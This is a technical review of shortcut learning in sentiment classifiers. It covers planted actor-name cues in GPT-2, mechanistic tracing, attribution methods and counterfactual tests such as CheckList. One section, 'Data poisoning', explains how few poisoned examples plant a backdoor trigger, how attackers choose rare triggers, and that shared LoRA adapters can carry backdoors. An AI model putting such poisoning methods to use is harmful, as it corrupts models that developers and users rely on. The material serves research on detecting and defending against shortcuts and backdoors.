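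One striking result should be ignored because its figures are inconsistent. When the planted word was "honestly" in Yelp reviews, Llama2-13b's accuracy reportedly fell from 72.7% to 16.9%, while the other two Llama models lost about 5 points. Its reported score on the 10,000 unmodified reviews, which lack the planted word, was 17.6%, or 1,760 correct answers. Half of the ordinary test reviews contain the word. Even if the model got all 5,000 of those right, it could get at most 1,760 of the rest right, for a total of 67.6%. That is below the reported 72.7%, so the three figures can't all describe the same model. They also seem to come from a single run.

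The benchmark also includes three training methods designed to resist shortcuts. A2R and CR (causal rationalization) first select the part of a text that justifies the label and then classify from that part. AFR fine-tunes BERT until it overfits, then retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the model handles badly.

None of them resisted every cue. A2R selects whole sentences, and the country or city is always in its own sentence, so A2R could leave it out. Its accuracy on Yelp barely changed with this cue (50.5% to 50.1%). Style affects every sentence, and A2R did worse than BERT with style cues, falling from 51.0% to 21.2% with formal and casual language. CR's macro F1, a score that weights each label equally, fell less than BERT's in 11 of the 12 settings, but CR was less accurate on most of the ordinary tests.

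AFR hardly helped against the "honestly" shortcut in Yelp, where its score fell from 64.1% to 36.9%. This is probably because, when the shortcut is at full strength, the training data contains no one-star reviews with the word and no five-star reviews without it, so AFR had no such reviews to give more weight to.

### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a cue much closer to the Spielberg example. Their dataset, ActorCorr, starts from IMDb film reviews. They used a program to find the actors' names, turned each name into a slot that could hold another name of the same gender, and kept only two sentences per review. They then put a "Good" actor into some positive training reviews and a "Bad" actor into some negative ones. The four pairs were Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, Meryl Streep and Kristen Stewart, Tom Hanks and Nicolas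 Cage, and Cate Blanchett and Megan Fox. (They chose the names arbitrarily and didn't mean to judge anyone's acting.)

The model was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Eshuijs and colleagues fine-tuned it on 24,862 reviews, one pair of actors at a time, and tested it on about 10,000 others, each with the original name, the Good actor and the Bad actor. Because only the name changes, this is also a counterfactual edit. With each planted actor in 0.3% of the training reviews, average accuracy was:

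| Review | Original actor | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

They summarise the harm as the average fall in accuracy when the name points to the wrong label, which is ((84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4)) / 2, or about 33 points. The names also improved accuracy when they pointed to the right label, as in Wang and Culotta's majority group.

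### Frequency and purity

At 0.3%, each actor appears in only 72 training reviews. The effect grows quickly with frequency, but it varies between actors. The table gives the fall in accuracy on negative reviews, in percentage points, when the Good actor replaces the original name:

| Share of training reviews | Freeman | Streep | Hanks | Blanchett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | −1 | 1 | −1 | 7 |
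| 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.3% | 24 | 51 | 41 | 30 |
| 1% | 82 | 68 | 70 | 73 |

At a frequency of 1%, or about 250 reviews, the model relied almost entirely on the name, and it correctly classified only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews containing the Good actor. Eshuijs and colleagues say that a frequency of 0.1%, about 25 reviews, already has a significant impact. That is true on average, but in these negative reviews the effect appeared for only two of the four actors. Each figure comes from one trained model, so the differences may be due more to chance in training than to the actors.

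Accuracy on reviews with their original actors stayed at about 77% whether the planted names were in 0.01% or 1% of the training reviews. The model trained with 0.01% was almost unaffected by the planted names, while the model trained with 1% got nearly every misleading review wrong, but this difference can't be detected from accuracy on the reviews with their original actors.

In these experiments, each planted actor appeared with only one label. Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the purity of the cue, which is the share of a name's appearances that have its usual label. With each name in 0.1% of the reviews and a purity of 80%, accuracy still fell by 4 points when the name was misleading. Each name then appeared in about 20 reviews with its usual label and 5 with the other. The z-statistic for this split is about 3, below Gardner and colleagues' threshold of 5. A link too weak to pass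 their test can apparently still affect a model, although 4 points is a small effect given how much results vary between actors at this frequency.

Names that occur naturally may have less influence than these planted ones. Cutting the reviews to two sentences removed much of the evidence of sentiment, and GPT-2 reached only 77% accuracy on what remained. A name helps a model more when the rest of the text is hard to classify. SST-2's texts are about as short, but BERT classifies them far more accurately.

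It's also unclear whether what matters is the number of examples or their share of the dataset. If it's the share, 0.1% of GLUE's 67,349 training rows would be 67 rows. Because the rows include nested fragments of the same sentence, about ten sentences could supply all 67 if each contributed six or seven rows with the name. Nobody seems to have tested whether models learn a shortcut as effectively from repeated fragments as from separate reviews.

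### The shortcut inside GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that turn a name into a label. The network represents each word piece as a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers (MLPs) process each position separately. Both add their output for each position to that position's vector. The researchers prompted the network to answer A for negative or B for positive, and the vector at the last position determines the answer.

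Because the final vector is a sum, each component's direct contribution to the answer can be measured. If $z$ is a component's output, and $W_u[A]$ and $W_u[B]$ are the vectors that the network uses to score the two answers, the contribution is

$$LD(z)=z\cdot\big(W_u[A]-W_u[B]\big)$$

A positive value favours "negative", and a negative value favours "positive". (This leaves out a normalisation step.)

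A component can favour a label for reasons unrelated to the name, so Eshuijs and colleagues also used a causal test called path patching. They ran the network on a positive review with the Bad actor's name, then ran it again with a random name of the same length and gender and saved every component's output from that second run. They then reran the Bad actor's version with one component's output replaced by the saved one, and measured how much the answer changed, averaged over 200 reviews.

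The largest change came from one attention head in the last layer, with smaller changes from two heads in the layer before it. Eshuijs and colleagues call these "Label Heads". The main head attended more to the planted name than to random names and pushed the answer towards the name's label. A second round of patching traced the information back mainly to the first MLP. It seems that early processing at the name's position adds information about the actor, and the late heads copy it to the last position as evidence for a label.

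They tested this account by adding the relevant signals from the Bad actor to reviews with random names. In positive reviews, the actual name lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%. The transferred signals lowered it to 72.1%, so the account explains a little over half of the drop.

Switching off the Label Heads reduced the average harm from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than one point. This is stronger evidence than an attribution score because it shows that stopping the model from using the name also removes most of the errors.

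Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model decides prematurely, before it has processed the whole review. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that the name contributes fixed evidence for one label, which later words may or may not outweigh. In GPT-2, the vector at a name can only contain information from the name and the words before it, so its evidence for a label can't reflect what the reviewer says next. But the last position also receives information from the rest of the review, and the final answer depends on all of this information.

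The method may work less well on natural shortcuts. When the planted names were rarer, more components contributed to the effect, and the most important head no longer distinguished the planted name from random ones. If natural shortcuts behave like the rare planted ones, there may be no small group of heads to switch off.

### Data poisoning

An attacker can plant a shortcut by adding training examples in which a chosen word or phrase, called a trigger, always has the label the attacker wants. The trained model then works normally unless the input contains the trigger. Researchers call this data poisoning, or a backdoor attack, and SST-2 has been a standard testbed for it. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* points out that a single token that correlates with a label can dominate predictions whether it got into the data by accident or by design.

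ActorCorr gives a rough idea of how few examples are needed. Altering about 250 of nearly 25,000 reviews made the name almost completely determine the prediction, and altering 72 was enough to cause many errors. An attacker can also make a shortcut easier to learn than an accidental one by choosing a rare phrase that never appears with another label and placing it in texts that contain little other evidence.

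Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, studied language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. In one test, they used a single date as the trigger. A normal model assigned 14,003 texts to one class and 10,997 to the other. After training with the date linked to the first class, the split was 24,686 to 314. With the date linked to the second class, it was 512 to 24,488. They had modified every training sample, so the test shows how completely a trigger can control a model's predictions, but not how few modified examples that requires.

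People often share the small files that LoRA produces, and others download them without closely checking how they behave. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in them.

### Planted cues in newer models

Recent experiments have applied the method to tasks other than sorting reviews. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) trained a model on multiple-choice questions in which 75% of the correct answers were option C. The share of the model's wrong answers that were C rose from roughly 30% to about 70%, although its overall accuracy fell only slightly. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) used Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. With one training method, average accuracy on one instruction-following task fell only from 40.1% to 37.1% when the planted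 correlation increased from 10% to 90%.

The effects can be much larger in classification. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In training, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, and the test set reversed these proportions. The average AUC was 0.27, where 0.5 is chance, so when comparing an attorney with a paralegal, the models usually rated the paralegal as more likely to be the attorney. The same models scored 0.76 without fine-tuning and 0.94 after training on balanced data.

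The models had also learned about the occupations. Matton and colleagues used another language model to rewrite each biography in two versions, one about a man and one about a woman, and averaged the predictions for the two. This raised the AUC to 0.91.

A second task shows why testing the model before fine-tuning matters. The models had to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and each solution came with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". After fine-tuning with opinions that were usually right, the AUC on the reversed test was 0.06. But it was already 0.11 before fine-tuning, so most of this deference to the user predated the planted shortcut.

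Matton and colleagues also work out how much an ideal model should rely on a planted cue. Suppose that, among texts with the same label, the cue $s$ is independent of the rest of the text. A model that fits the training data perfectly then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of label 1:

$$b(s)=\log\frac{p(s\mid y=1)}{p(s\mid y=0)}$$

If label 1 is "paralegal", this is log 19 for women and −log 19 for men. If the rest of a biography makes "paralegal" 80% likely, the odds are 4 to 1. A woman's name and pronouns raise them to 76 to 1, or about 99%, while a man's lower them to 4 to 19, or about 17%. This large shift is correct for the training data and becomes a mistake only when the proportions change.

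The same calculation gives a rough comparison of planted and natural cues. Changing the gender in this experiment multiplies the odds by 19 × 19 = 361. In the original training data from which Matton and colleagues took their biographies, 85% of the paralegals and 38% of the attorneys were women, so the factor is only about 9. The factor is also 9 for the invented collection in which 180 of 200 Spielberg reviews are positive and the other reviews are evenly split. An ideal model would rely on his name even less than this factor suggests, because the name and the praise around it are partly the same evidence.

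## Searches for shortcuts in models already trained on SST-2

Researchers who plant a cue know which word to check, but those studying a model trained on ordinary SST-2 must first find suspect words among the thousands in its vocabulary. Two studies looked for such shortcuts in BERT, and their results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues listed SST-2 shortcuts including "recycled", "seal", "sitcom" and "longest". Ravuru and Srivastava tested five patterns that correlate with SST-2's labels and found that BERT used none of them.

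### Ranking words by attention

Wang and colleagues trained BERT on GLUE's phrase-level training set and looked for the words with the highest attention scores, which set how much each word contributes to the vector BERT uses to predict the label. They averaged the last layer's scores over the attention heads.

Let $a$ be a word's score in one text. They multiplied it by the model's confidence and gave it a negative sign if the model predicted "negative":

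$$\tilde a=\begin{cases} a\,p_{\text{pos}} & \text{if } p_{\text{pos}}>p_{\text{neg}}\\ -a\,p_{\text{neg}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They then averaged $\tilde a$ over all the places where word $t$ occurs and divided by the total for the vocabulary, which gives $I_t$. A word that occurs only once or twice can get a high average by accident, so the final score includes a penalty based on the word's count $c_t$:

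$$\hat I_t=\log I_t-\frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

With λ = 8, a word that occurs once loses 11.5 points and a word that occurs 100 times loses 1.7. Some words will have a negative $I_t$, and the published formula doesn't cover them because a negative number has no logarithm. The choice of λ matters more than is ideal. Raising it from 4 to 10 replaced 22 of the top 50 words, although smaller changes replaced fewer.

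The top words for SST-2, such as "terrific" and "impeccable", are ones a sentiment classifier should use, so a high attention score alone doesn't show that a word is a shortcut.

### Comparison with Yelp and replacement by synonyms

The next step was to run the same model on Yelp reviews, which mostly concern restaurants and other local businesses. After rescaling the scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues ranked words by the difference:

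$$d_t=\tilde I_t^{\,\text{SST-2}}-\tilde I_t^{\,\text{Yelp}}$$

Words like "great" should score high in both datasets and drop down the list. A director's name should stay near the top, because it is useless for judging a restaurant. But "ambitious" should also stay near the top, because it is rare in restaurant reviews, even though it is real praise for a film.

To remove words like "ambitious" from the list of suspected shortcuts, they replaced each word with synonyms from word vectors and two databases, WordNet and DBpedia. They compared the model's accuracy on the original sentences, $acc_t$, with its accuracy on the altered ones, $acc'_t$, and dropped every word for which the difference was below a threshold δ. If the model relies on a word's meaning, its accuracy should change little when a synonym replaces the word. A larger drop suggests that the model has memorised a chance link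 to that particular word.

In their examples from Amazon kitchen reviews, changing one word reversed the prediction without changing the reviewer's opinion. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about a bread container turned the prediction from negative to positive, and replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" in a review of a remote control turned it from positive to negative.

However, a replacement removes one word and adds another, so the model may have reacted to "loaf", or to the odd phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", rather than to the loss of "bread". If the model was nearly undecided about a review, almost any edit could change its prediction. Replacing random words in the same reviews would have shown how often such edits change predictions anyway, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

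### The question put to the judges

After each step, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the words at the top of the list. This is the share that they classed as shortcuts on SST-2:

| Ranking after | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Comparison with Yelp | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Replacement by synonyms | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The number of shortcuts in the top 50 rose from 1 to 2 and then to 16. Wang and colleagues list ten shortcuts: "recycled", "seal", "sitcom", "longest", "fallen", "qualities", "rises", "impact", "translate" and "emphasizes". None is the name of a director or actor, although the paper's opening example is about Spielberg.

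The judges saw each word with a few sentences that contained it and answered the question "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". If they said no, the word counted as a shortcut, as even "the" would have if it had been on the list. The judges knew nothing about the model or how often the word occurred with each label, so their answers can't show that BERT uses a word.

The 0.32 therefore doesn't mean that a third of what BERT learned from SST-2 is spurious. Most words in a film review express no opinion, so 50 words drawn at random from the vocabulary would probably get a much higher figure. The 0.02 after the first step is a good result for BERT, because people thought that 49 of the 50 words it attended to most do determine the sentiment.

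"Determine" is also a strict criterion, so a judge might answer no even while accepting that a word contributes to the sentiment. For example, "recycled" is a criticism when a reviewer applies it to a plot, and "longest" is one in "the longest 90 minutes of my life". The judges agreed with each other fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. For 21 of 25 words, seeing every sentence with the word led to the same answer as seeing five.

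Comparing datasets is safer than interpreting any one figure because the judges answered the same question for each dataset. For a model trained on kitchen reviews, 39 of the top 50 words counted as shortcuts after the first step. By this measure, the SST-2 model attended far more to opinion words than the kitchen model did.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on data with a known shortcut. They used biographies of surgeons and physicians from which other researchers had removed 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender predicted occupation. Six of the method's top ten words were gender words such as "she" and "mrs.", and its top 50 included 9 of the 12 gender words on a prepared list. The method can evidently find a strong shortcut, but the SST-2 words are weaker candidates. Masking them in training raised accuracy on kitchen reviews by only 0.3 percentage points.

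### How reliable attribution methods are

Attention is only one way to score words, and other attribution methods often score the same text differently. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from SST-2 that contains the name "eastwood". Of four common methods, one gave the name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle. Someone who suspected that BERT relied on actors' names could find support for or against this, depending on the method.

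To learn which attribution methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in SST-2 and two other datasets. They added 20% more training texts, each containing invented tokens that determined its label. A BERT model trained on the expanded data classified at least 99.7% of new texts with these tokens correctly, while one trained on the original data classified 50% correctly. The first model must therefore have been using the tokens, so a good attribution method should rank them at the top.

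Most of the methods start from the gradient $\nabla_{x_i}f$, which measures how the model's output $f$ responds to small changes in the vector $x_i$ of word $i$. The gradient is itself a long list of numbers, one for each number in the vector, and the methods differ in how they reduce it to a single score:

- The gradient norm is the length of the list, $\lVert\nabla_{x_i}f\rVert_2$, so large numbers count whether they are positive or negative.
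- The gradient mean is their average, in which positive and negative numbers can cancel.
- Gradient times input is $\nabla_{x_i}f\cdot x_i$, which combines the gradient with the word's own vector.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank text to the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.

LIME works without gradients. It hides random sets of words, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them.

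The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT on SST-2. The planted cue was a single token, a token that counted only if another was present, or a pair of tokens whose order determined the label.

| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME (3,000 samples, unknown-word token) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
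| Integrated gradients (mask token as blank) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Gradient mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The simplest method did best, and details that papers often omit made a large difference. Taking the norm of the gradient found nearly every token, while taking the mean of the same gradient missed more than half. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* had earlier found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to its use of averages.

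The ranking doesn't carry over to other networks. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, gradient times input found every single-token cue in SST-2, while the gradient norm found only about half of the tokens in the two-token cues. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) casts doubt on whether such methods can reliably detect spurious correlations. It recommends a "dry run", in which developers first try a method on a model that is certain to use a known feature.

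Even the gradient norm's near-perfect score is limited evidence about how well it would work on ordinary SST-2. Every text in the test contained a planted cue, so the score reflects missed cues but not false alarms. The method ranks some word highest in every text, even when the model uses no shortcut. The planted tokens also determined the label by themselves, whereas "eastwood" would be at most one of several influences.

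The comparison didn't include attention. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that attention scores can mislead a search for shortcuts because redundant information can bias them. Their method instead traces the output of individual attention heads back to the words in the text, and they report that it is effective at detecting shortcuts such as the actors' names they planted.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attribution methods may not reflect how a model works. When they repeated their search with integrated gradients in place of attention, the judges' figure for the top 50 rose only from 0.32 to 0.34. This similarity is weak evidence that the attributions reflect how the model works, since integrated gradients did poorly on BERT and the judges' answers don't depend on what the model uses.

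A more recent study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026), also suggests that agreement between methods is weak evidence. The researchers worked with SST-2 and GPT-2, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used three attribution methods to score 116 of these features for their influence on sentiment. They then boosted each feature in turn and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

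With one of Xie and Al-Moubayed's two sentiment classifiers, the methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were close to zero or slightly negative. In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to change their sentiment and checked whether the methods identified the features that had changed. The AUC was 0.79 when they added a clause expressing an opinion and 0.52, about chance, when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. These scores are for internal features of a model without fine-tuning, so they don't carry over directly to word scores in BERT.

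### Patterns written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, starts from the data and uses no attribution methods. The language model GPT-4o gets unlabeled training texts in batches of 40 and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One SST-2 pattern is true if the text contains "worst", "cheap" or "lazy". A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and a program removes near-duplicates.

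Because the patterns are code, a program can apply them to thousands of texts and always get the same answer. UNMASK uses a sample of 5,000, of which it holds back 30%. For each pattern and label, it counts the texts that have the pattern with the label ($a$), the pattern without the label ($b$), the label without the pattern ($c$), and neither ($d$). The odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

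A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a statistically significant result after UNMASK corrects for the number of patterns. The pattern must then pass again on held-out texts, which removes many that passed the first time by chance. UNMASK ranks the remaining patterns by a combination of strength, frequency and precision, and keeps the top ten.

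The ten patterns for SST-2 have a mean odds ratio of 4.94. They include "best", "terrific" or "perfect" for positive texts (4.93) and "love", "enjoy" or "liked" (3.87). The strongest pattern, with an odds ratio of 14.51, covers phrases such as "not enough" and "too much" in negative texts. Without it, the mean would be 3.9.

The published statistics imply small counts. They fit a held-back set of about 1,500 texts, 57% of them positive, in which the "not enough" pattern occurs five times, always in negative texts. The "worst", "cheap" or "lazy" pattern would occur nine times, seven of them negative. (It has exactly the same statistics as a pattern with "awful" and "horrible". The paper explains this by saying that both occur in the same texts, but the two have no word in common, so a coincidence of small counts seems likelier.)

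It isn't clear which version of SST-2 this was. Ravuru and Srivastava give an average length of 19 tokens, which fits complete sentences, but the share of positive examples, 57%, is closer to that of GLUE's phrase-level set.

### Testing patterns with edits that keep the label

To test whether a model uses a pattern, UNMASK has GPT-4o edit texts to remove it without changing the correct label. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model labels the new text without knowing the old label. For each accepted edit, the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label $y$ is

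$$\Delta p=p(y\mid x_{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x)$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. A person checked 100 accepted edits from two other datasets, MNLI and CivilComments (online comments labelled toxic or not), and found that 94 kept their label.

| Data | Patterns tested on BERT | Confirmed | Average change, in points |
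|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5 | 0 | −0.26 over all five |
| IMDb | 8 | 0 | −0.67 over all eight |
| MNLI | 10 | 9 | −6.7 to −15.0 for the nine |
| CivilComments | 10 | 10 | −24 to −67 |

The other five SST-2 patterns occurred in too few texts to test. The sentiment results come from one BERT model and one random seed, while the other two tasks had three seeds and RoBERTa models as well.

In MNLI, removing word overlap between the two sentences caused the largest drop, 15 points. Removing negation words from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. RoBERTa used the overlap, negation and length patterns but not three rarer combinations that BERT used, such as "is" or "was" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second.

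A test can also fail to confirm a pattern because it is too small. For the pair of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no", the average drop was 7.4 points, about the same as for negation. But only 27 different texts had usable edits, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect they measured, so the pattern is unconfirmed rather than ruled out. They give no sample sizes for SST-2, though an average change of a quarter of a point doesn't suggest that the tests missed a large effect.

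When a model is very confident, as Schwartz and Stanovsky's RoBERTa model was with the sentence about a "great surprise", a small change in probability can mean a large change in the odds. If an edit lowers the probability of "positive" from 99.90% to 99.64%, the drop is only 0.26 percentage points, but the odds fall from 999:1 to about 277:1. The same proportional drop in the odds could change the prediction for a more ambiguous text.

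### What an edit that preserves sentiment can test

All ten SST-2 patterns are expressions of opinion, which makes it odd to call them spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava formally define a spurious correlation as any attribute $a$ for which

$$P(y\mid a)\neq P(y)$$

By this definition, as in the competency view, "terrible" and "spielberg" are equally spurious. GPT-4o was given narrower instructions, to propose patterns that the task doesn't require, but it proposed sentiment words anyway.

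Suppose UNMASK tests the word "worst" with the text "the worst film of the year". The edited text must stay negative without using "worst", as in "a film that fails at everything it tries". The published instructions, which are for the inference task, forbid swapping in a near-synonym. BERT gets a clearly negative text both times, so a competent classifier should give the same answer.

The published example of an MNLI edit shows that removing a pattern can easily leave its meaning in place. The original sentence said that "neither" Hindu "nor" Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. The edited version said that they "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". The program accepted the edit as free of negation words because "cannot" wasn't on its list.

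The SST-2 result therefore shows that BERT's predictions didn't depend on those particular words when the text expressed the same opinion differently. It doesn't show that BERT ignores "worst", or that it would handle "not the worst film of the year" correctly. Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected the result because the task measures sentiment words. In an appendix, they also say that models have learned to ignore these correlations, but that doesn't follow from the result.

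The test could still have shown heavy dependence on particular words, as it did for a BERT model trained to detect toxicity. Removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" from toxic CivilComments texts, while keeping the texts toxic, lowered that model's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points, even though insults are much of what a toxicity task measures. The BERT model trained on SST-2 apparently didn't depend heavily on particular words, at least for the five patterns tested.

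### Why the two studies seem to disagree

None of the ten shortcuts that Wang and colleagues list appears in UNMASK's SST-2 patterns, so the finding that BERT used none of five patterns is not evidence for or against "recycled" or "sitcom" being shortcuts.

The studies are compatible where they overlap. "Terrific" is near the top of the attention ranking and also appears in one of UNMASK's patterns. A model can attend strongly to "terrific" and still give the same prediction when another expression of praise replaces it. Wang and colleagues treat this stability as the sign of a genuine word, and UNMASK found it for all five patterns it could test.

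For "recycled", "sitcom" and the other words, the only evidence is that BERT attended to them more on SST-2 than on Yelp and that replacing them with synonyms changed its accuracy. UNMASK's edits would test these words more strictly, because the method includes a check that the label stays the same. The results would also be more informative than those for "worst", because an editor can usually remove "sitcom" from a review without having to restate the opinion.

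Neither study establishes whether BERT uses names. Ravuru and Srivastava say that UNMASK can't detect topic or style, because neither can be written as a simple rule about the text. A surname can be written as such a rule, but UNMASK would probably miss it. If a surname occurs in 0.3% of the 5,000 texts, about five of the texts held back will contain it. Even if all five are positive, the probability of that without any real link is 0.57⁵, or about 6%, so the name fails the 5% threshold. A name that occurs only in negative texts could pass, because the probability is then about 1.5%. The actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted were just as rare, yet they caused GPT-2 to make many errors.

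## Tests that edit a sentence and compare predictions

Researchers can edit a sentence and run the classifier again to see whether its prediction changes, for example after adding "not" or replacing the director's name. A high score on SST-2 doesn't show how either edit would affect the prediction.

Some edits reverse the sentiment, so the prediction should flip. If it doesn't, the model has missed something that matters to the sentiment. Other edits change something irrelevant, such as a name, and the prediction should stay the same. If it changes, the model has used that irrelevant detail. This second test is a practical check of the counterfactual invariance that Veitch and colleagues defined.

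### One sentence with both kinds of edit

The sentence "spielberg tells this simple story with real warmth ." is invented in the style of SST-2. Changing "with real warmth" to "without any warmth" should flip the prediction, but changing "spielberg" to "harris" should not.

Suppose a simple classifier adds 3 to its total for "spielberg", 1.5 for "with real warmth", −1.5 for "without any warmth" and nothing for the other words:

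| Name | Ending | Correct label | Total | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spielberg | with real warmth | positive | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| harris | with real warmth | positive | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| spielberg | without any warmth | negative | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| harris | without any warmth | negative | −1.5 | 0.18 |

If the researcher compares only the predicted labels, this classifier passes the name test on the original sentence because it predicts "positive" for both names. It fails the flip test, but so would a classifier that didn't treat "without" as a negation. Only the last two rows together show that the name caused the error. A test for a name shortcut needs sentences in which the name pushes the prediction toward the wrong label, or at least a record of how much the predicted probability changes.

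### The 2013 tests of negation and "but"

Socher and colleagues used edits of the first kind in their test of 21 negated positive sentences. One edit changed "most compelling" to "least compelling", which should turn the prediction negative.

A model could do well on negated positive sentences by treating every negation as a sign of negative sentiment. The tests therefore also negated negative sentences. "The movie was not terrible" is less negative than "The movie was terrible" but isn't necessarily praise. A model therefore passed if its prediction became less negative, even if the predicted label stayed the same.

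The table also includes their 131 "X but Y" sentences, for which a model had to label both parts and the combination correctly.

| Model | Negated positive sentences | Negated negative sentences | "X but Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram Naive Bayes | 19.0% | 27.3% | 27% |
| RNN | 33.3% | 45.5% | 36% |
| MV-RNN | 52.4% | 54.6% | 37% |
| RNTN | 71.4% | 81.8% | 41% |

The RNN is a simpler tree network that lacks the RNTN's multiplying term. The MV-RNN gives each word a matrix as well as a vector.

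On the negated negative sentences, the RNN and the MV-RNN did no better than chance, since a model whose predictions moved up or down at random would score about 50%. Their average predictions barely moved. The RNTN's average prediction moved in the right direction, and the RNTN is the only one of the four models that seems to have handled both kinds of negation.

But the sets are very small. The paper doesn't give the size of the second one, but all four scores are multiples of 1/11, so it probably had 11 sentences or a small multiple of 11. If it had 11, the RNTN's lead over the MV-RNN would be three sentences. The 41% for "but" also looks worse than it is, because a sentence counts as correct only if the model gets three answers right. A model that got each answer right 74% of the time, independently, would score 41%.

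### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a general method for such tests based on how software engineers test programs. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as replacing "San Jose" with "Denver". A directional test makes a change that should move the prediction in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive.

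Users get many sentences from one idea by writing a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing. Filling the slots in every combination gives hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food."

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2 (92.7% and 94.8% accurate on that dataset). The material concerned airlines, because the companies advertised their services for social media. SST-2 has no neutral class, so they counted the two research models' predictions as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. These are the failure rates:

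| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Changing a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
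| Changing a place | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

The first three rows each give one example from a larger set. For the first two rows, either "positive" or "neutral" counted as correct. For the last two rows, a model failed if its label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

Ordinary testing on SST-2's development set had not revealed the negation failures. About 18% of the set's sentences contain a negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of these correctly, only about one percentage point below its overall accuracy. In many of these sentences, the negation is probably close to the word it affects, or other words also indicate the sentiment.

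BERT seems to have missed negations that were some distance from the word they affected, rather than treating "not" as a sign of negative sentiment. If it had used that shortcut, it would have failed on "The food is not poor", but it usually got such sentences right. It would also have passed on the sentence about the pilot, which contains "wouldn't" and is negative, but it usually failed there.

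The results for names don't show a shortcut either. Changing a person's name changed BERT's prediction in 6.6% of cases, compared with 10.2% for replacing neutral words, such as "the" with "our", and 5.2% for swapping two neighbouring letters. BERT's predictions on airline tweets were somewhat unstable under all three kinds of edit. The names were ordinary first names such as Sharon and Erin, so the test doesn't show whether BERT relies on Spielberg's name in film reviews.

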